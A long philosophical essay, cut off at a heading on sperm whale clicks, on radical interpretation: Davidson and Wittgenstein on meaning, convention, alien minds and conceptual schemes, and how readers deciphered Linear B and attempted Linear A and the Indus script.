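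Davidson also used triangulation to explain how mistakes are possible. Hossein Khani, in *Davidson's Wittgenstein*, connects this with Wittgenstein's remark that thinking one is obeying a rule is not the same as obeying it. Davidson thought that for a child who had never dealt with anyone else, there would be no difference between a response that seemed right and one that was right. A teacher who responds to the same things can correct the child when she calls a chair a table, and the child can eventually learn that people may believe something that isn't so.

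Davidson concluded that only creatures that have communicated with others can have thoughts. In "Rational Animals" (1982), he discussed the philosopher Norman Malcolm's example of a dog chasing a cat. The cat runs towards an oak but swerves and climbs a maple instead. The dog barks at the oak, and we naturally say that it thinks the cat is up there. Davidson asked whether the dog also believes that the oak is a tree, or that it is the same tree the cat climbed last time. He argued that a creature must understand that beliefs can be false in order to have any, and that it can learn this only by communicating. He granted that we have no better way to explain the dog's behavior than by attributing beliefs to it, but added that somebody might explain a heat-seeking missile in the same way.

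The argument depends on the premise that a believer must know what a belief is, and this is hard to accept. If the dog sees the cat in the maple and runs to that tree, it seems to have corrected a mistake without thinking about mistakes. Hopkins finds a more modest view in Wittgenstein. In *Wittgenstein, Davidson, and Radical Interpretation* he says that we can often see what a creature is doing without relying on speech, but that it is doubtful how far we can then attribute precise thoughts to it. On this view, the dog may believe *something* about the cat and the oak, although no English sentence captures exactly what.

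Ellis doubts that we can draw conclusions about what minds are from how they are interpreted. Davidson could learn about the nature of belief from an imaginary interpreter only if an interpreter could discover every belief. Ellis finds little argument for this in Davidson's writings, and what he does find already relies on interpretation. Davidson did argue that listeners must be able to find out what words mean, because people use words to communicate. But a belief that is never expressed isn't used to communicate, and someone who thinks of beliefs as inner states can reasonably ask why an interpreter should be able to discover it.

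Davidson required more communication with others here than Wittgenstein seems to have required, since Wittgenstein allowed that an explorer might translate people who speak only in monologue. If these people had never communicated with anyone, Davidson would have denied that they spoke a language or had thoughts at all. But the two views may be easier to reconcile, because Wittgenstein doesn't say how these people learnt to talk. If their parents taught them and they later stopped talking to each other, Davidson could accept them as speakers too.

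### Mrs Malaprop and the need for conventions

Davidson thought that speakers need other people, but he denied that they need conventions. He contrasted conversation with chess. Chess players usually want to win, or at least present themselves as wanting to. The rules completely define winning, and people can want to win for its own sake. Hossein Khani reports that Davidson found no use of language with all three features. For example, somebody who asks to borrow an umbrella usually wants an umbrella, but the rules of English don't define getting one.

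According to Ludwig, Davidson still thought in his 1970 lectures that speakers rely on conventions that determine when their sentences are true. By the mid-1980s he thought conventions were useful but not essential.

His best-known argument concerns Mrs Malaprop, a character in Sheridan's play *The Rivals* who misuses long words. When she says "a nice derangement of epitaphs", she means a nice arrangement of epithets, and the audience understands her. Davidson, in *A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs*, explains this by distinguishing two theories a listener has. The prior theory is how he is prepared to interpret a speaker before she speaks. The passing theory is how he actually interprets what she says on that occasion. A listener who has never met Mrs Malaprop expects "epitaphs" to mean epitaphs. When that makes no sense, he notices that the word sounds like "epithets" and takes her to mean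 that.

For Mrs Malaprop to succeed, her listener's passing theory must match the one she intends him to use. Neither learnt that theory in advance, and it may not work for her next sentence. Their prior theories, which they did learn in advance, can differ without preventing understanding. Davidson therefore concluded that there is no such thing as a language, if a language is a set of shared rules that people learn beforehand and then apply. Speakers reach agreement by "wit, luck, and wisdom", and by what they already know about words and each other. He thought this happens all the time, such as when somebody uses a new nickname.

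Davidson argued that a speaker fails when her listener doesn't understand her as she intended, whether or not she follows custom. This doesn't allow her to mean anything she likes. In *Through the Looking-Glass*, Humpty Dumpty uses "glory" to mean "a nice knockdown argument", and Alice has no idea what he is talking about. He knows she can't understand him, so he can't have intended her to. When a critic accused the philosopher Keith Donnellan of sharing Humpty Dumpty's theory of meaning, Donnellan replied that he could now end with "There's glory for you" and his readers *would* understand. Davidson agreed, because Donnellan had given them the clues they needed.

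Ludwig contrasts this with Wittgenstein's claim, in remark 199, that there can't have been just one occasion in history when somebody followed a rule. For Davidson, a word can mean something on one occasion that it means on no other. His view is therefore harder to apply to Wittgenstein's tribe without games than to ordinary talk, since he could agree that two people can't play chess where there is no custom of playing games but deny that they need a custom to talk.

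One might object that Mrs Malaprop is a poor example, because we understand her only by knowing what "epitaph" and "epithet" ordinarily mean. Davidson accepted that listeners rely on what they have learnt, but denied that they must have learnt the same things as the speaker. He also described two people with unrelated languages who are left alone together. One can make himself understood by consistently using a few sounds for things he believes they can both see. The sounds needn't come from his native language, since his listener doesn't know it.

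After a week of this, the two people would probably have some conventions. Bennett, in *Davidson Review*, uses the philosopher David Lewis's account of convention, in which everyone relies on true beliefs about how the others behave. When a man says "connive" and we realise that he means "conspire", we have no convention with him, because he doesn't know that we are correcting him. The two strangers, though, might each know how the other uses "water". Interpretation would then have produced conventions without needing them to begin.

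Gustafsson complains in *Systematic Meaning and Linguistic Diversity* (1998) that Davidson's attack on convention was not radical enough. If slips, nicknames and malapropisms show that people don't rely on conventions, he argues, they also undermine the idea that systematic theories can account for meaning. Davidson's partial answer was that when Mrs Malaprop says "epitaph" for "epithet", the word takes over the whole role of "epithet" in her speech. She can go on to say that one epitaph was ruder than another, or that she has run out of epitaphs, and we will understand her. This requires a system, but not necessarily a separate theory of an entire language for every slip.

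Conventions matter more when the speaker and the listener can't adjust to each other. A lawyer who draws up a will doesn't know who will read it, and she won't be there to notice if they look puzzled, so she has to use words as she expects most people to understand them. Davidson said much the same about giving directions to a taxi driver we know nothing about. He could still maintain that conventions are only a practical necessity, but a reader who has only a written text may find it hard to do without them.

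### What the interpreter must find similar

Davidson read the *Investigations* closely in the 1950s but didn't connect it with radical interpretation until Hopkins pointed out the resemblance. Like Wittgenstein, Davidson held that words can't have meanings that only the speaker could know. Both also thought that an interpreter must find the speakers like herself in some way. In a passage Ludwig quotes, Davidson says there must be "others enough like oneself". A child could not learn "table" from a teacher who grouped things quite differently, because he would see no pattern in what she said.

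Suppose the interpreter notes five things whenever she asks Kurt about "Es regnet": whether it is raining, windy, dark and cold, and whether he is alone. These can combine in 32 ways. The sentence might be true in any selection of the 32, so there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible conditions for its truth. Each time Kurt answers in a new combination, he rules out half of those that remain. After 20 combinations, even if he never made a mistake, 2¹², or 4,096, would still fit all his answers. One is that it is raining. Another might be that it is raining, except when it is warm, dark and windy and Kurt is alone.

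The interpreter doesn't consider that last possibility because rain stands out for her as one kind of thing, and she assumes it does for Kurt. She could test it by visiting him on such a night, but even if she noted more than five things, there would always be other possibilities, as there were with the variants of chess. She has to start with the ones that seem natural to her, and she will make progress only if they are also fairly natural to him.

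This likeness is much less than a shared culture, and less than Baker and Hacker's human way of acting. An interpreter might not need to share it completely. Once she had worked out a few dozen of Kurt's words, she could learn that he groups things by colour more often than by weight, even if she would do the opposite. She would then know about his sense of similarity without sharing it. But she could learn this only from words she had already interpreted, so she needs some likeness at the start.

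Human interpreters can also draw on their own experience, which Davidson did not allow his imaginary interpreter to do. Ludwig points out that she may not assume that Kurt is a fellow human being and infer what his mind is like from her own. She must justify everything by his behaviour, including the claim that he holds a sentence true. Ludwig asks whether anybody could succeed on those terms. It is a fair question, since people can also say things as a joke, as a rehearsal or to test a microphone, and we usually tell the difference by signs we know from our own lives. Gross, in *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*, replies to Ludwig and his co-author Ernest Lepore by distinguishing the claim that behavioural evidence would be enough from the claim that an interpreter must use nothing else. Davidson might need only the first, weaker claim. Real interpreters could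 then use their own experience to reach more quickly the conclusions that a patient stranger could also reach.

Smith (2006), in *Davidson, Interpretation and First-Person Constraints on Meaning*, thinks that the interpreter's evidence leaves out the speaker's own awareness of what he means. When Kurt speaks, he has this awareness immediately, without observing himself. A theory that fitted his behaviour might still give his words a meaning he would reject. Smith agrees that nobody can mean something that others could never know, but denies that what a speaker means must therefore be apparent in his behaviour. He suggests adding the speaker's and listener's experience to Davidson's triangle. Davidson could answer that Kurt's rejection of an interpretation would itself be behaviour for the interpreter to take into account. That is a good answer if she can explain her interpretation to him,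 but by then she has already done most of the interpreting.

At the beginning, the interpreter has only Kurt's sounds and whatever stands out to her in the scene. She could notice the rain without needing shelter from it or knowing what Kurt's neighbours do when it falls. But a creature that lived so slowly that an afternoon's rain seemed to last an instant might never think to guess that Kurt was talking about rain.

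## Could there be a mind that no human being could interpret?

Wittgenstein's best-known remark about a mind unlike ours is that if a lion could talk, we wouldn't be able to understand it. By itself, the remark suggests that even the most patient human interpreter might fail to understand some speakers. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued that nobody can make sense of a wholly untranslatable language. The two views are easier to reconcile than they seem, because Wittgenstein was probably not talking about translation.

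### The talking lion

The remark about the lion comes from the last part of the *Investigations*, which recent editors print as a separate fragment on the philosophy of psychology. Two remarks earlier, Wittgenstein mentions the traveller who can't find his feet in a strange country. In the remark between, he calls the sentence "I can't know what is going on in him" a picture, which expresses a conviction without giving reasons for it.

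Baker and Hacker read Wittgenstein's remark about the talking lion as a claim about meaning. They thought a lion's natural behaviour is so far from ours that no noise it made would count as speech, and that a talking lion in a fairy tale is really a human being in a lion's shape. In *God, Lions, and Englishwomen*, Schroeder (2018) finds this plausible but doubts that Wittgenstein meant it. Somebody who says "If I were you, I would stop smoking" isn't discussing whether one person could be another, and Wittgenstein could likewise suppose that a lion talks without asking whether it could. Hans-Johann Glock suggested instead that lions might have a language of growls and roars that we could never learn. Schroeder replies that Wittgenstein wrote that we could not understand *him*, the lion, not his language.

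Wittgenstein's drafts support Schroeder. In one, he adds that a certain kind of behaviour makes the lion an enigma to us. In another, he says that we wouldn't necessarily understand someone even if he expressed everything "within him". Schroeder concludes that Wittgenstein was attacking the idea that we understand others by seeing what is in their minds. A male lion that takes over a pride may kill the cubs of the previous male. An observer who found the killing strange would find it just as strange if the lion had announced his intention first.

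Steven Burns also thought that Wittgenstein's target was the appeal to hidden inner states. According to Bifford and Moser (2024), in *Talking Lions*, he also explained what we would be missing instead. Speaking is a skill that other speakers recognise, so a talking lion would need a community of talking lions, and the significance of what it said would depend on their way of life. Burns thought we would need years to build up the shared practices that ordinary understanding requires, so the difficulty would be serious but not permanent.

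Sandis's *If Some People Looked Like Elephants and Others Like Cats* (2015) discusses Wittgenstein's troubled friendship with the economist Piero Sraffa. In August 1949, Wittgenstein wrote to Sraffa that some people can hardly make themselves understood to each other because their whole lives are different. He added that we are misled because people look so alike, and that if some looked like elephants and others like cats or fish, we wouldn't expect them to understand each other. Sandis distinguishes understanding a person from understanding the person's words, and calls the barrier between such people biographical.

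Given the drafts, Schroeder and Burns are probably right about Wittgenstein's target, and Sandis describes well what we would still lack if the lion spoke. On all three readings, we could translate the lion's words, so the remark gives no reason to think there could be a speaker whose words nobody could translate.

### Hunger, fear and pain

Critics have complained that lions are not so mysterious. Sandis (2025), in *Understanding the Lion for Real*, quotes one who suggests that Wittgenstein should have got off his couch and watched some animals. Lions go hungry, run from danger and limp when a paw hurts. In the old story, Androcles sees that a lion has a thorn in its paw and pulls it out, although the lion can't tell him about it. Wittgenstein could have agreed. Three remarks before the one about the lion, he says that when he sees someone writhing in pain with evident cause, he doesn't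 think the person's feelings are hidden from him.

The critics are right against anyone who thinks that nothing a lion said would make sense to us. "I'm hungry" would probably be among the first sentences we translated. But sharing a need doesn't mean agreeing on how to meet it. Sandis mentions an episode of the cartoon *Futurama* in which two aliens watch the comedy *Friends* and laugh at all the jokes, but then one asks why Ross, the largest friend, doesn't simply eat the other five.

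Learning to predict a lion might not help us understand it either. Schroeder recalls a Monty Python sketch about a bed salesman who puts a bag over his head whenever anyone says "mattress", and takes it off when his colleagues stand in a tea chest and sing "Jerusalem". His customers can soon predict what he will do, but they still don't understand him. Schroeder thinks that, in the most demanding sense, we understand people only if we could imagine acting as they do, which requires some affinity in taste and moral attitude. By that standard, a vegetarian may fail to understand her butcher. Even if we couldn't understand a lion in this sense, we might still be able to interpret its mind.

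Sandis goes further in *Wittgenstein and why AI cannot talk to animals*, suggesting that animals may have concepts that humans lack, because sharing a concept means sharing a form of life. If so, we might be unable to translate some of what a talking animal said. But we can often find out what a concept applies to without taking part in the life it belongs to. A talking dog might have one word for a lamp-post that a stranger has visited and another for one that a neighbour has visited. We couldn't smell the difference, but we could record who visited and learn to use both words correctly.

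### Davidson's argument about conceptual schemes

A conceptual scheme is a supposed way of organising experience, which might differ between peoples or species. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf thought that the Hopi of Arizona pictured the world so differently from us that nobody could "calibrate" their language with English. The historian Thomas Kuhn said that scientists in different traditions live in different worlds. Davidson pointed out that Whorf used English to give the content of Hopi sentences, and that Kuhn was brilliant at describing old science in modern terms. If people have different points of view, there must be a common map on which we can place those views, so they are not wholly incomparable.

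Davidson's first premise is that a creature with a scheme has a language, and that two languages express the same scheme if we can translate one into the other. So two creatures would have wholly different schemes only if nobody could translate any significant range of one's sentences into the other's language.

A quick argument against the possibility of a mind that no human could interpret is that any evidence that we can't interpret some activity as speech seems to be equally good evidence that it isn't speech. Davidson thought this was true, but he didn't want to assume it, since that would make translatability into a familiar language part of the definition of a language. He therefore asked what else could show that untranslatable sounds were a language.

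Davidson's opponents answered that every language is related in some way to something outside all languages. According to Davidson, they described a conceptual scheme as either organising this thing or fitting it, and they took the thing to be either the world or experience.

Davidson argued that you can only organise something made up of several things. You can organise a closet by arranging the shoes and shirts in it, but you would be bewildered if told to leave the contents alone and organise the closet itself. A language that organises the world must therefore sort the things in it. If we can pick out the same things, we can say how the other language sorts them, and we have begun to translate it. Experience would also have to consist of separate events, such as stubbing a toe or hearing an oboe, and a language for sorting those would be very like ours.

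Whole sentences are what fit the evidence or fail to fit it. A theory can fit the evidence we have and still be false, so Davidson considered a theory that fits all possible evidence, past, present and future. He thought that saying such a theory fits is just another way of saying it is true. An alien scheme would then be a set of sentences that are largely true but we can't translate.

Davidson's last premise is that we don't understand truth in a language independently of translation. He relied on Tarski's test for a theory of truth, which uses a translation of each sentence to state when it is true. For example, "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. Nobody could apply this test to a language that nobody could translate. Davidson concluded that "true but not translatable" gives us no usable way to identify an alien conceptual scheme.

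He then turned to partial failures of translation. Suppose you and a friend are watching a ketch, a boat with a small second mast, and your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." A yawl has its second mast further back. Your friend may have misjudged where the mast is, but if he has good eyesight and a clear view, he more probably uses "yawl" for what you call a ketch. You can ask which it is only because you agree about nearly everything else, including that there is a boat in front of you. This is the principle of charity again. With less of this agreement, it would be harder to say what the two of you disagree about.

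Davidson thought that even where some disagreement remains, no evidence can force us to say that it concerns concepts rather than beliefs. He imagined being a Minister of Scientific Language who orders people to talk about states of the body instead of feelings. If they obeyed, he couldn't tell from their new vocabulary whether they had given up the old ideas, because they might be using the new words to express the same ideas.

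Davidson inferred that we could never be in a position to judge that others had concepts or beliefs radically different from ours. But he did not conclude that all speakers share one scheme. He argued that if we can't make sense of the claim that schemes differ, we can't make sense of the claim that they are the same either.

### Nagel's people with a permanent mental age of nine

The premise about truth is open to doubt. Tarski's test is a way to check a theory of truth for a language we can translate. It doesn't follow that sentences we can't translate are not true. A speaker of fourteenth-century English had no words for translating a modern sentence about photons, but the sentence is still true. Davidson could reply that English was able to grow, and did. But if he allows any amount of growth, he is claiming only that we could translate every language into a language that English might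 become, whose speakers might be very unlike us.

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), the American philosopher Thomas Nagel objected that Davidson was an idealist, by which he meant someone who holds that whatever exists must be something we could possibly conceive. Nagel compared us with people who have a permanent mental age of nine. Some truths are beyond them, however well anyone teaches them. There might also be beings as far above us as we are above these people, and they might understand things that we could never conceive. If one of the people with a mental age of nine suspected that some things would always be beyond him, he would be right, and it would be odd if the same suspicion made no sense when we had it.

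Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, complains that Nagel never answers Davidson's argument from Tarski and only explains why its conclusion is hard to believe. He also defends Davidson with an example. A child who knows the rules of chess watches a player resign and asks why. The players use the board to explain how the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves, but the child can't follow. Further tests reveal that the child will never be able to follow explanations this complicated. The child has every concept in the explanation, including those of a king and a move, but can't grasp how they fit together.

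Adults are in the child's position with some chess endgames. Computers have found positions with only seven pieces in which one side can force checkmate but may need more than five hundred moves to do it. A grandmaster can play through the moves without seeing the purpose of most of them.

Edward infers that our language may be able to express truths that we can't understand. Davidson denied only that another language could express truths that ours could not. He could therefore accept that superior beings know things we could never conceive, as long as somebody could express them in English.

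This answers the charge of idealism, but it doesn't help a human interpreter much. Davidson's interpreter matches a speaker's sentences with conditions that she can recognise for herself. If she couldn't follow an English sentence, she couldn't tell whether it matched what the superior being had said, so she would have to take the translation on trust. Edward's example also concerns truths that involve only familiar concepts. Nagel's people might lack some of the concepts, as a young child may lack the idea of a logarithm.

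Even so, people with a mental age of nine would know that we were speaking. They could talk to us about food, weather and games, and would stop understanding us only when we turned to mathematics or politics. Nagel's example therefore supports the possibility of a partial failure of translation alongside a great deal of agreement. It shows that some thoughts could be beyond us, but not that a speaker's every sentence could be.

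### A chain of interpreters

Davidson also considered how small differences might add up to a total one. Perhaps we can translate Saturnian into English, and the Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but we can't translate Plutonian into English. In a longer chain where each step preserved 95 per cent of the sentences that reached it, fewer than 5 per cent would be left after sixty steps.

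Davidson asked how we would know that the Saturnian was translating Plutonian. He might tell us so, but then we would wonder whether we had translated his words correctly.

We could check, however. Suppose the Saturnian also interprets for us among the Venusians, and we later learn Venusian and find that his translations were accurate thousands of times. We would then know what he means by "translate" and have good reason to believe him when he says he is translating the Plutonians. We would have even better reason if he ordered goods from Pluto, told us what was coming, and the right goods arrived. We couldn't say what the Plutonians had said to him, but we would have evidence that they had said something. Most of us believe on similar grounds that specialists in distant branches of mathematics understand one another.

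The Saturnian can interpret the Plutonians, so they would not be beyond all interpretation, but it may still be that no human being could interpret them. Davidson may be right that we couldn't discover such speakers by trying to translate them ourselves, but he hasn't shown that we couldn't learn of them from somebody else.

### Frege's beings with another logic

The speakers discussed so far are hard to interpret, but they reason as we do. In the preface to his *Basic Laws of Arithmetic*, the German logician Gottlob Frege imagined beings who don't. He was arguing against philosophers who treated the laws of logic as descriptions of how people think. He objected that a claim can be true even if everybody thinks it's false, so the laws of truth can't be laws about what people accept.

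David Cerbone examines Frege's argument in a chapter of Crary and Read's *The New Wittgenstein* (2000). Frege asked what his opponents would say about beings whose laws of thought flatly contradicted ours and led them to contrary results in practice. They could say only that those laws hold for the beings and ours hold for us. Frege himself would call this "a hitherto unknown kind of madness" and ask which laws were correct.

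Cerbone doubts that Frege described a real possibility, and thinks Frege himself was divided about it. Cerbone compares "I cannot think illogically" with "I cannot jump over the Empire State Building". I could draw a cartoon of the jump, but I have no idea what to draw for the illogical thought. *The Search for Logically Alien Thought* (Conant 1991) traces the problem through Kant and Frege to the young Wittgenstein, who held that we couldn't draw a limit to thought without thinking what lies beyond it.

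Davidson's method suggests why the beings are so hard to describe. Suppose we have translated their word "kon" as "and" and their word "ne" as "not", and that they accept "It is raining kon ne it is raining" and every other sentence of that form. They seem to believe every contradiction. But if "kon" means "or", they are only saying that it is raining or it isn't. We can test this by using "kon" to join two ordinary sentences, only one of which is true. If they accept the result, we should translate "kon" as "or" and stop regarding them as irrational.

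If no translation of "kon" made sense of their answers, we would no longer have reason to think that it was a logical word, or to say that they contradicted us. Smaller departures from ordinary logic are possible. The philosopher Graham Priest holds that a few contradictions are true, including that the sentence "This sentence is false" is both true and false. His readers can understand him because he reasons about most things as they do.

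### People who price wood by area

Wittgenstein complained that Frege never said what his unknown kind of madness would be like. In notes from the late 1930s on the foundations of mathematics, Wittgenstein described a possible example. Some people pile timber in heaps of different heights and sell it at a price proportionate to the area each heap covers. They justify this by saying that of course you must pay more if you buy more timber.

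Suppose they charge one coin per square metre of ground. A heap two metres long, two metres wide and three metres high contains twelve cubic metres of wood and costs four coins. A buyer could restack it half a metre high over twenty-four square metres and sell it back for twenty-four coins.

Wittgenstein imagined trying to correct these people by taking a heap they considered small and spreading out its logs. This might convince them, but they might instead say that it is now a lot of wood and costs more. Then, he thought, we would presumably conclude that they don't mean what we mean by "a lot of wood", and that they have a different system of payment.

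Riegelnik, in *Understanding Wittgenstein's Wood Sellers*, discusses an influential reading by Barry Stroud. Stroud thought Wittgenstein was trying to avoid two mistakes: Frege's view, on which the wood sellers must be insane, and the view that there are ways of counting and calculating quite different from ours. The sellers seem comprehensible at first, but Stroud argued that they become less so as we try to fit our own categories to the rest of their lives. We would have to ask, for example, whether they think a man shrinks when he shifts his weight from two feet to one, or whether a carpenter who spreads out his planks thinks he can now build a bigger house. Canfield has criticised Stroud's verdict.

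Cerbone goes further and takes the example to show that logically alien practices are impossible. Other readers reply that Wittgenstein often treated our concepts as natural to us but partly arbitrary, and people with different concepts as a real possibility. His 1939 lectures give them some support. In them he suggested that the sellers might not live by selling wood, and so might not much care what they got for it. A king might once have told them to keep the height the same and measure only length and width, and they might later have stopped bothering about the height. He asked what was wrong with that, since they got along all right.

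But this history makes the sellers intelligible by making them more like us, since we also have plenty of customs that have outlived their purpose. We still don't know what they believe about quantities of wood. The British philosopher Bernard Williams thought that we use such imaginary people to find out how far we could depart from our own way of thinking before the result stopped making sense to us. In that sense they are alternatives *for* us rather than real alternatives *to* us.

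Real children make a mistake rather like the sellers'. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget found that young children who see two equal rows of counters often say that one row has more after somebody spreads it out. We can easily conceive of this. We know roughly what misleads the children, most of them stop making the mistake within a few years, and they don't have to trade in wood. If adults went on making it while they bought, built with and burnt wood every day, we would need to explain why none of this ever corrected them.

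We can therefore conceive of the sellers as people with an odd custom, or as people who make a childish mistake. But nobody has described people who mean what we mean by "more wood", calculate competently, and still disagree with us about every heap. That supports Stroud on this example, though not the general claim that every mind must reason as we do, since we may be unable to describe a mind that doesn't.

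### A barrier or a matter of degree?

Anyone who describes an alien mind in detail has to say what it wants, believes or responds to, and so already interprets it. The lion, the people with a mental age of nine and the wood-sellers are all partly intelligible, as we should expect, because we couldn't have a detailed example of a completely unintelligible mind.

The evidential question is therefore one of degree. If a creature's behaviour is our only evidence, the more of it we fail to interpret, the less reason we have to say that the creature means anything. We can find out that we are missing part of what it means only if we understand some of the rest.

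The constitutive question is harder to settle. Davidson needed his premise about truth and translation to get from what we could recognise to what there could be, and that premise is doubtful. His argument also concerns only creatures with a language, so it covers a mind that communicates with nobody only if he was right that such a creature can't have thoughts. His argument therefore doesn't rule out minds that no human being could interpret in any respect. If the Saturnian had never told us about the Plutonians, we might have picked up their conversations for centuries and mistaken them for static.

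## What did readers of lost scripts and animal calls rely on?

Davidson's interpreter can see the rain while Kurt talks about it. The first modern readers of Linear B had only clay tablets written by palace scribes in Crete and mainland Greece between about 1450 and 1200 BC. The archaeologist Arthur Evans began digging up the tablets at Knossos in 1900, but nobody has found one with a translation. Michael Ventris, an English architect, worked out how to read them in 1952.

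### Kober's word endings and Ventris's grid

Evans could tell that many of the tablets were accounts because the scribes drew small pictures of men, women, horses, chariots and pots, and put numbers after them. In some lists the last number was the sum of the others, so the word in front of it probably meant "total". Before anybody could pronounce this word, the American classicist Alice Kober knew roughly what it meant and showed that it had one form in lists of men and another in lists of women.

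Besides the pictures, the script has about 87 signs. That is too many for an alphabet and far too few for every word to have its own sign, so each sign probably stood for a syllable. Lyons (2024), in *The decipherment of Linear B*, credits Kober with noticing that some words kept the same root but changed their endings, as words do in Latin.

A Latin example shows what she could do with such words. Suppose somebody wrote Latin with one sign for each syllable and left off final consonants. *Dominus* and *domini* would become do-mi-nu and do-mi-ni, and *amicus* and *amici* would become a-mi-cu and a-mi-ci. A reader who knew no Latin could see that the last sign changed in each pair. The reader could guess that the signs for "nu" and "ni" began with the same consonant, and that those for "nu" and "cu" ended with the same vowel. The four signs could then go in a table, with a row for each consonant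 and a column for each vowel, before the reader knew what any of them sounded like.

Kober arranged ten signs in this way. Ventris extended the table into a grid. Chadwick (1970), who worked with him after the breakthrough, reproduces the grid as it stood on 28 September 1951. Gonville and Caius College compares the work to filling in a Sudoku. Once Ventris knew the sound of one sign, he knew the consonant of every sign in its row and the vowel of every sign in its column.

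Ventris got his first sounds from two clues, according to the University of Cambridge. One sign appeared very often at the beginning of words, and he guessed that it was "a". In a script of syllables, a vowel in the middle of a word is usually written together with a consonant as one sign, so a sign for a vowel alone appears mostly at the start. Another sign resembled the sign for "ni" in a later script from Cyprus that scholars could already read.

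Ventris then asked whether Kober's words might be names of towns. Lyons points out that the patterns Kober had found were missing from the tablets at Pylos, on the mainland. Grammatical endings ought to turn up wherever people write a language, but clerks in Pylos had little reason to write about small towns in Crete. PRI (2013) compares the changing endings to "Brooklyn" and "Brooklynite". The New York Review of Books notes that Kober was right that the language had inflections, although these words didn't prove it.

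One of the words began with "a" and had "ni" as its third sign. Its second sign was in the same column as "ni" and so had the same vowel, which gave Ventris *a-?i-ni-?*. The harbour of Knossos was called Amnisos, which would be spelled *a-mi-ni-so*. If that was right, he could look for the name Knossos.

| Word | What the grid and earlier guesses gave | Town |
|---|---|---|
| a-mi-ni-so | a-?i-ni-? | Amnisos |
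| ko-no-so | ?o-no-so | Knossos |
| tu-ri-so | ?-?i-so | Tylissos |

When Ventris guessed that a sign stood for "so", he changed the reading of every other word that contained it, and of every sign in the same row or column of his grid. He therefore could not choose sounds freely to suit each name, unlike the listener in the kitchen, who could freely choose a chess move for each noise.

As Ventris filled in more sounds, Greek words appeared. The word for "total" became *to-so*, like the Greek for "so much", and words beside the lists of women became *ko-wo* and *ko-wa*, early forms of "boy" and "girl". He had expected the language to be related to Etruscan, so he was not just finding what he hoped to find.

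A better test came from a tablet that Ventris had not used. The American archaeologist Carl Blegen dug it up at Pylos in 1952, and the following spring he tried reading it with the sounds Ventris had assigned to the signs. Beside a picture of two three-legged cauldrons he read *ti-ri-po-de*, "tripods". Further along, the words for "four-handled", "three-handled" and "without handles" stood next to drawings of pots with four handles, three handles and none.

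Judson's *The Undeciphered Signs of Linear B* describes the tablets as the palaces' records of the people, animals and goods they controlled. Ventris's own society also kept lists and added them up, and he shared that background with the scribes. He had to learn the geography of ancient Crete, but he didn't need to know what it was like to owe wool to a palace or to make an offering to the gods on its lists.

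Ventris's greatest help, however, was Greek. People had kept speaking and teaching it since the palaces burnt down, so he could look up words that Davidson's interpreter would have had to learn from scratch. He was recognising a known language, which is much easier than interpreting one for the first time.

A program can do part of the work of decipherment without having lived in any society. Language Log's *Toward the decipherment of Harappan* reports that an algorithm by Jiaming Luo and his colleagues took two or three hours to match 67.3 per cent of the Linear B words it was tested on with their Greek equivalents, but the team had already chosen Greek as the language for comparison.

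### Linear A and the Indus script

Linear A, the older Cretan script from which Linear B developed, records an unknown language, but scholars can still understand some words. Many signs look alike in the two scripts and probably had similar sounds, so scholars can read the name of the town Phaistos, *pa-i-to*, on Linear A tablets. They also know that *ku-ro* meant "total", because it comes before the sum at the end of a list. They can pronounce most of the other words but don't know what they mean.

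Salgarella (2025), in *Writing in Bronze Age Crete*, still counts Linear A as undeciphered, though she thinks scholars have learnt a good deal from the inscriptions and the places where they were used. Scholars have little text to work with. CNR's *A major addition to the Linear A corpus* (2025) counts 1,534 inscriptions with 7,574 signs, about five signs each. Kanta, Nakassis and colleagues describe the longest inscription, from the excavation at Knossos, in *An archaeological and epigraphical overview of some inscriptions*. It has about 119 signs, according to Language Hat.

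More text would help, but the amount needed depends on what the reader already knows. The American mathematician Claude Shannon calculated that about thirty letters are usually enough to break a code that replaces each letter of an English text with another. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ ways to swap the letters, but normally only one turns the passage into English. Linear A's 7,574 signs would probably be enough if somebody knew the language. A reader who doesn't know it can't tell when she has found the right sounds, because she doesn't know what a correct sentence looks like.

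AI Clambake's *AI Engineer Claims to Have Cracked Linear A* (2026), written by an acquaintance of the engineer, Tom Di Mino, reports that he claims the script records an extinct Semitic language, and that linguists at Rutgers and Cambridge were reviewing his work in June. Mint's *Cracking the code* says that he first guessed that one word in a prayer came from a Semitic root meaning "to dwell". He then used programs written with AI to test the guess on other inscriptions, and eventually assigned sounds to 40 signs and compiled a lexicon of 408 words.

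That leaves fewer than nineteen signs of surviving text for each word in the lexicon. Mint warns that researchers can find scattered matches for almost any hypothesis in so small a collection. To test Di Mino's reading, they need something like Blegen's tablet, a new text with pictures or sums that could contradict his translation.

The script of the Indus civilisation is harder still to decipher. The civilisation flourished more than four thousand years ago in what is now Pakistan and north-west India. BBC's *A million-dollar challenge to crack the script of early Indians* reports about 4,000 inscriptions, again averaging five signs. Nobody knows which language they record or how the signs sounded. In January 2025, the state of Tamil Nadu offered a million dollars for a decipherment. According to The Indian Express' *The Indus Code*, the computer scientist Rajesh Rao received about 200 emails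 in the next two months from people who thought they had deciphered the script.

National Geographic's *Has Indus Script Really Been Cracked?* (2026) describes a November 2026 attempt to decipher the script by Siva Raj, a data scientist who used the AI system Claude. Raj assumed that most signs stood for whole words and that many seals carried names and titles. Claude guessed what the signs depicted, such as a fish, translated those words into Old Tamil, Sanskrit and Munda, and checked which language's proper names best fitted the seals. The best fit was Tamil. As a control, Raj scrambled the signs and ran the test again.

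Scrambling the signs can show whether their order matters, but order could matter in any language. Harsha Garlapati, an information architect, tried a more relevant control by running Japanese through the same code, which produced a Japanese reading of a seal too. Nobody thinks the Indus people spoke Japanese, so a method that can produce a Japanese reading gives little support to a Tamil one.

The Indus signs may not record a language. Some scholars compare them with coats of arms, and *Indus Signs as Merchant Marks* (2025) treats them as marks that traders used alongside seals and weights. Parpola (2025), in *Most recent iteration of the same claim*, rejects the argument that they are not writing and has proposed readings for about two dozen signs. If they were only traders' marks, they still meant something to the people who unloaded the goods, but a linguist would find no verbs in them.

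Like us, the Indus merchants traded and owned things, and archaeologists have learnt where they left their seals, so we can guess what the seals were for. To read them, we would also need a related language, a bilingual text or an inscription that lets us check a proposed reading.

### Sperm whales and their clicks

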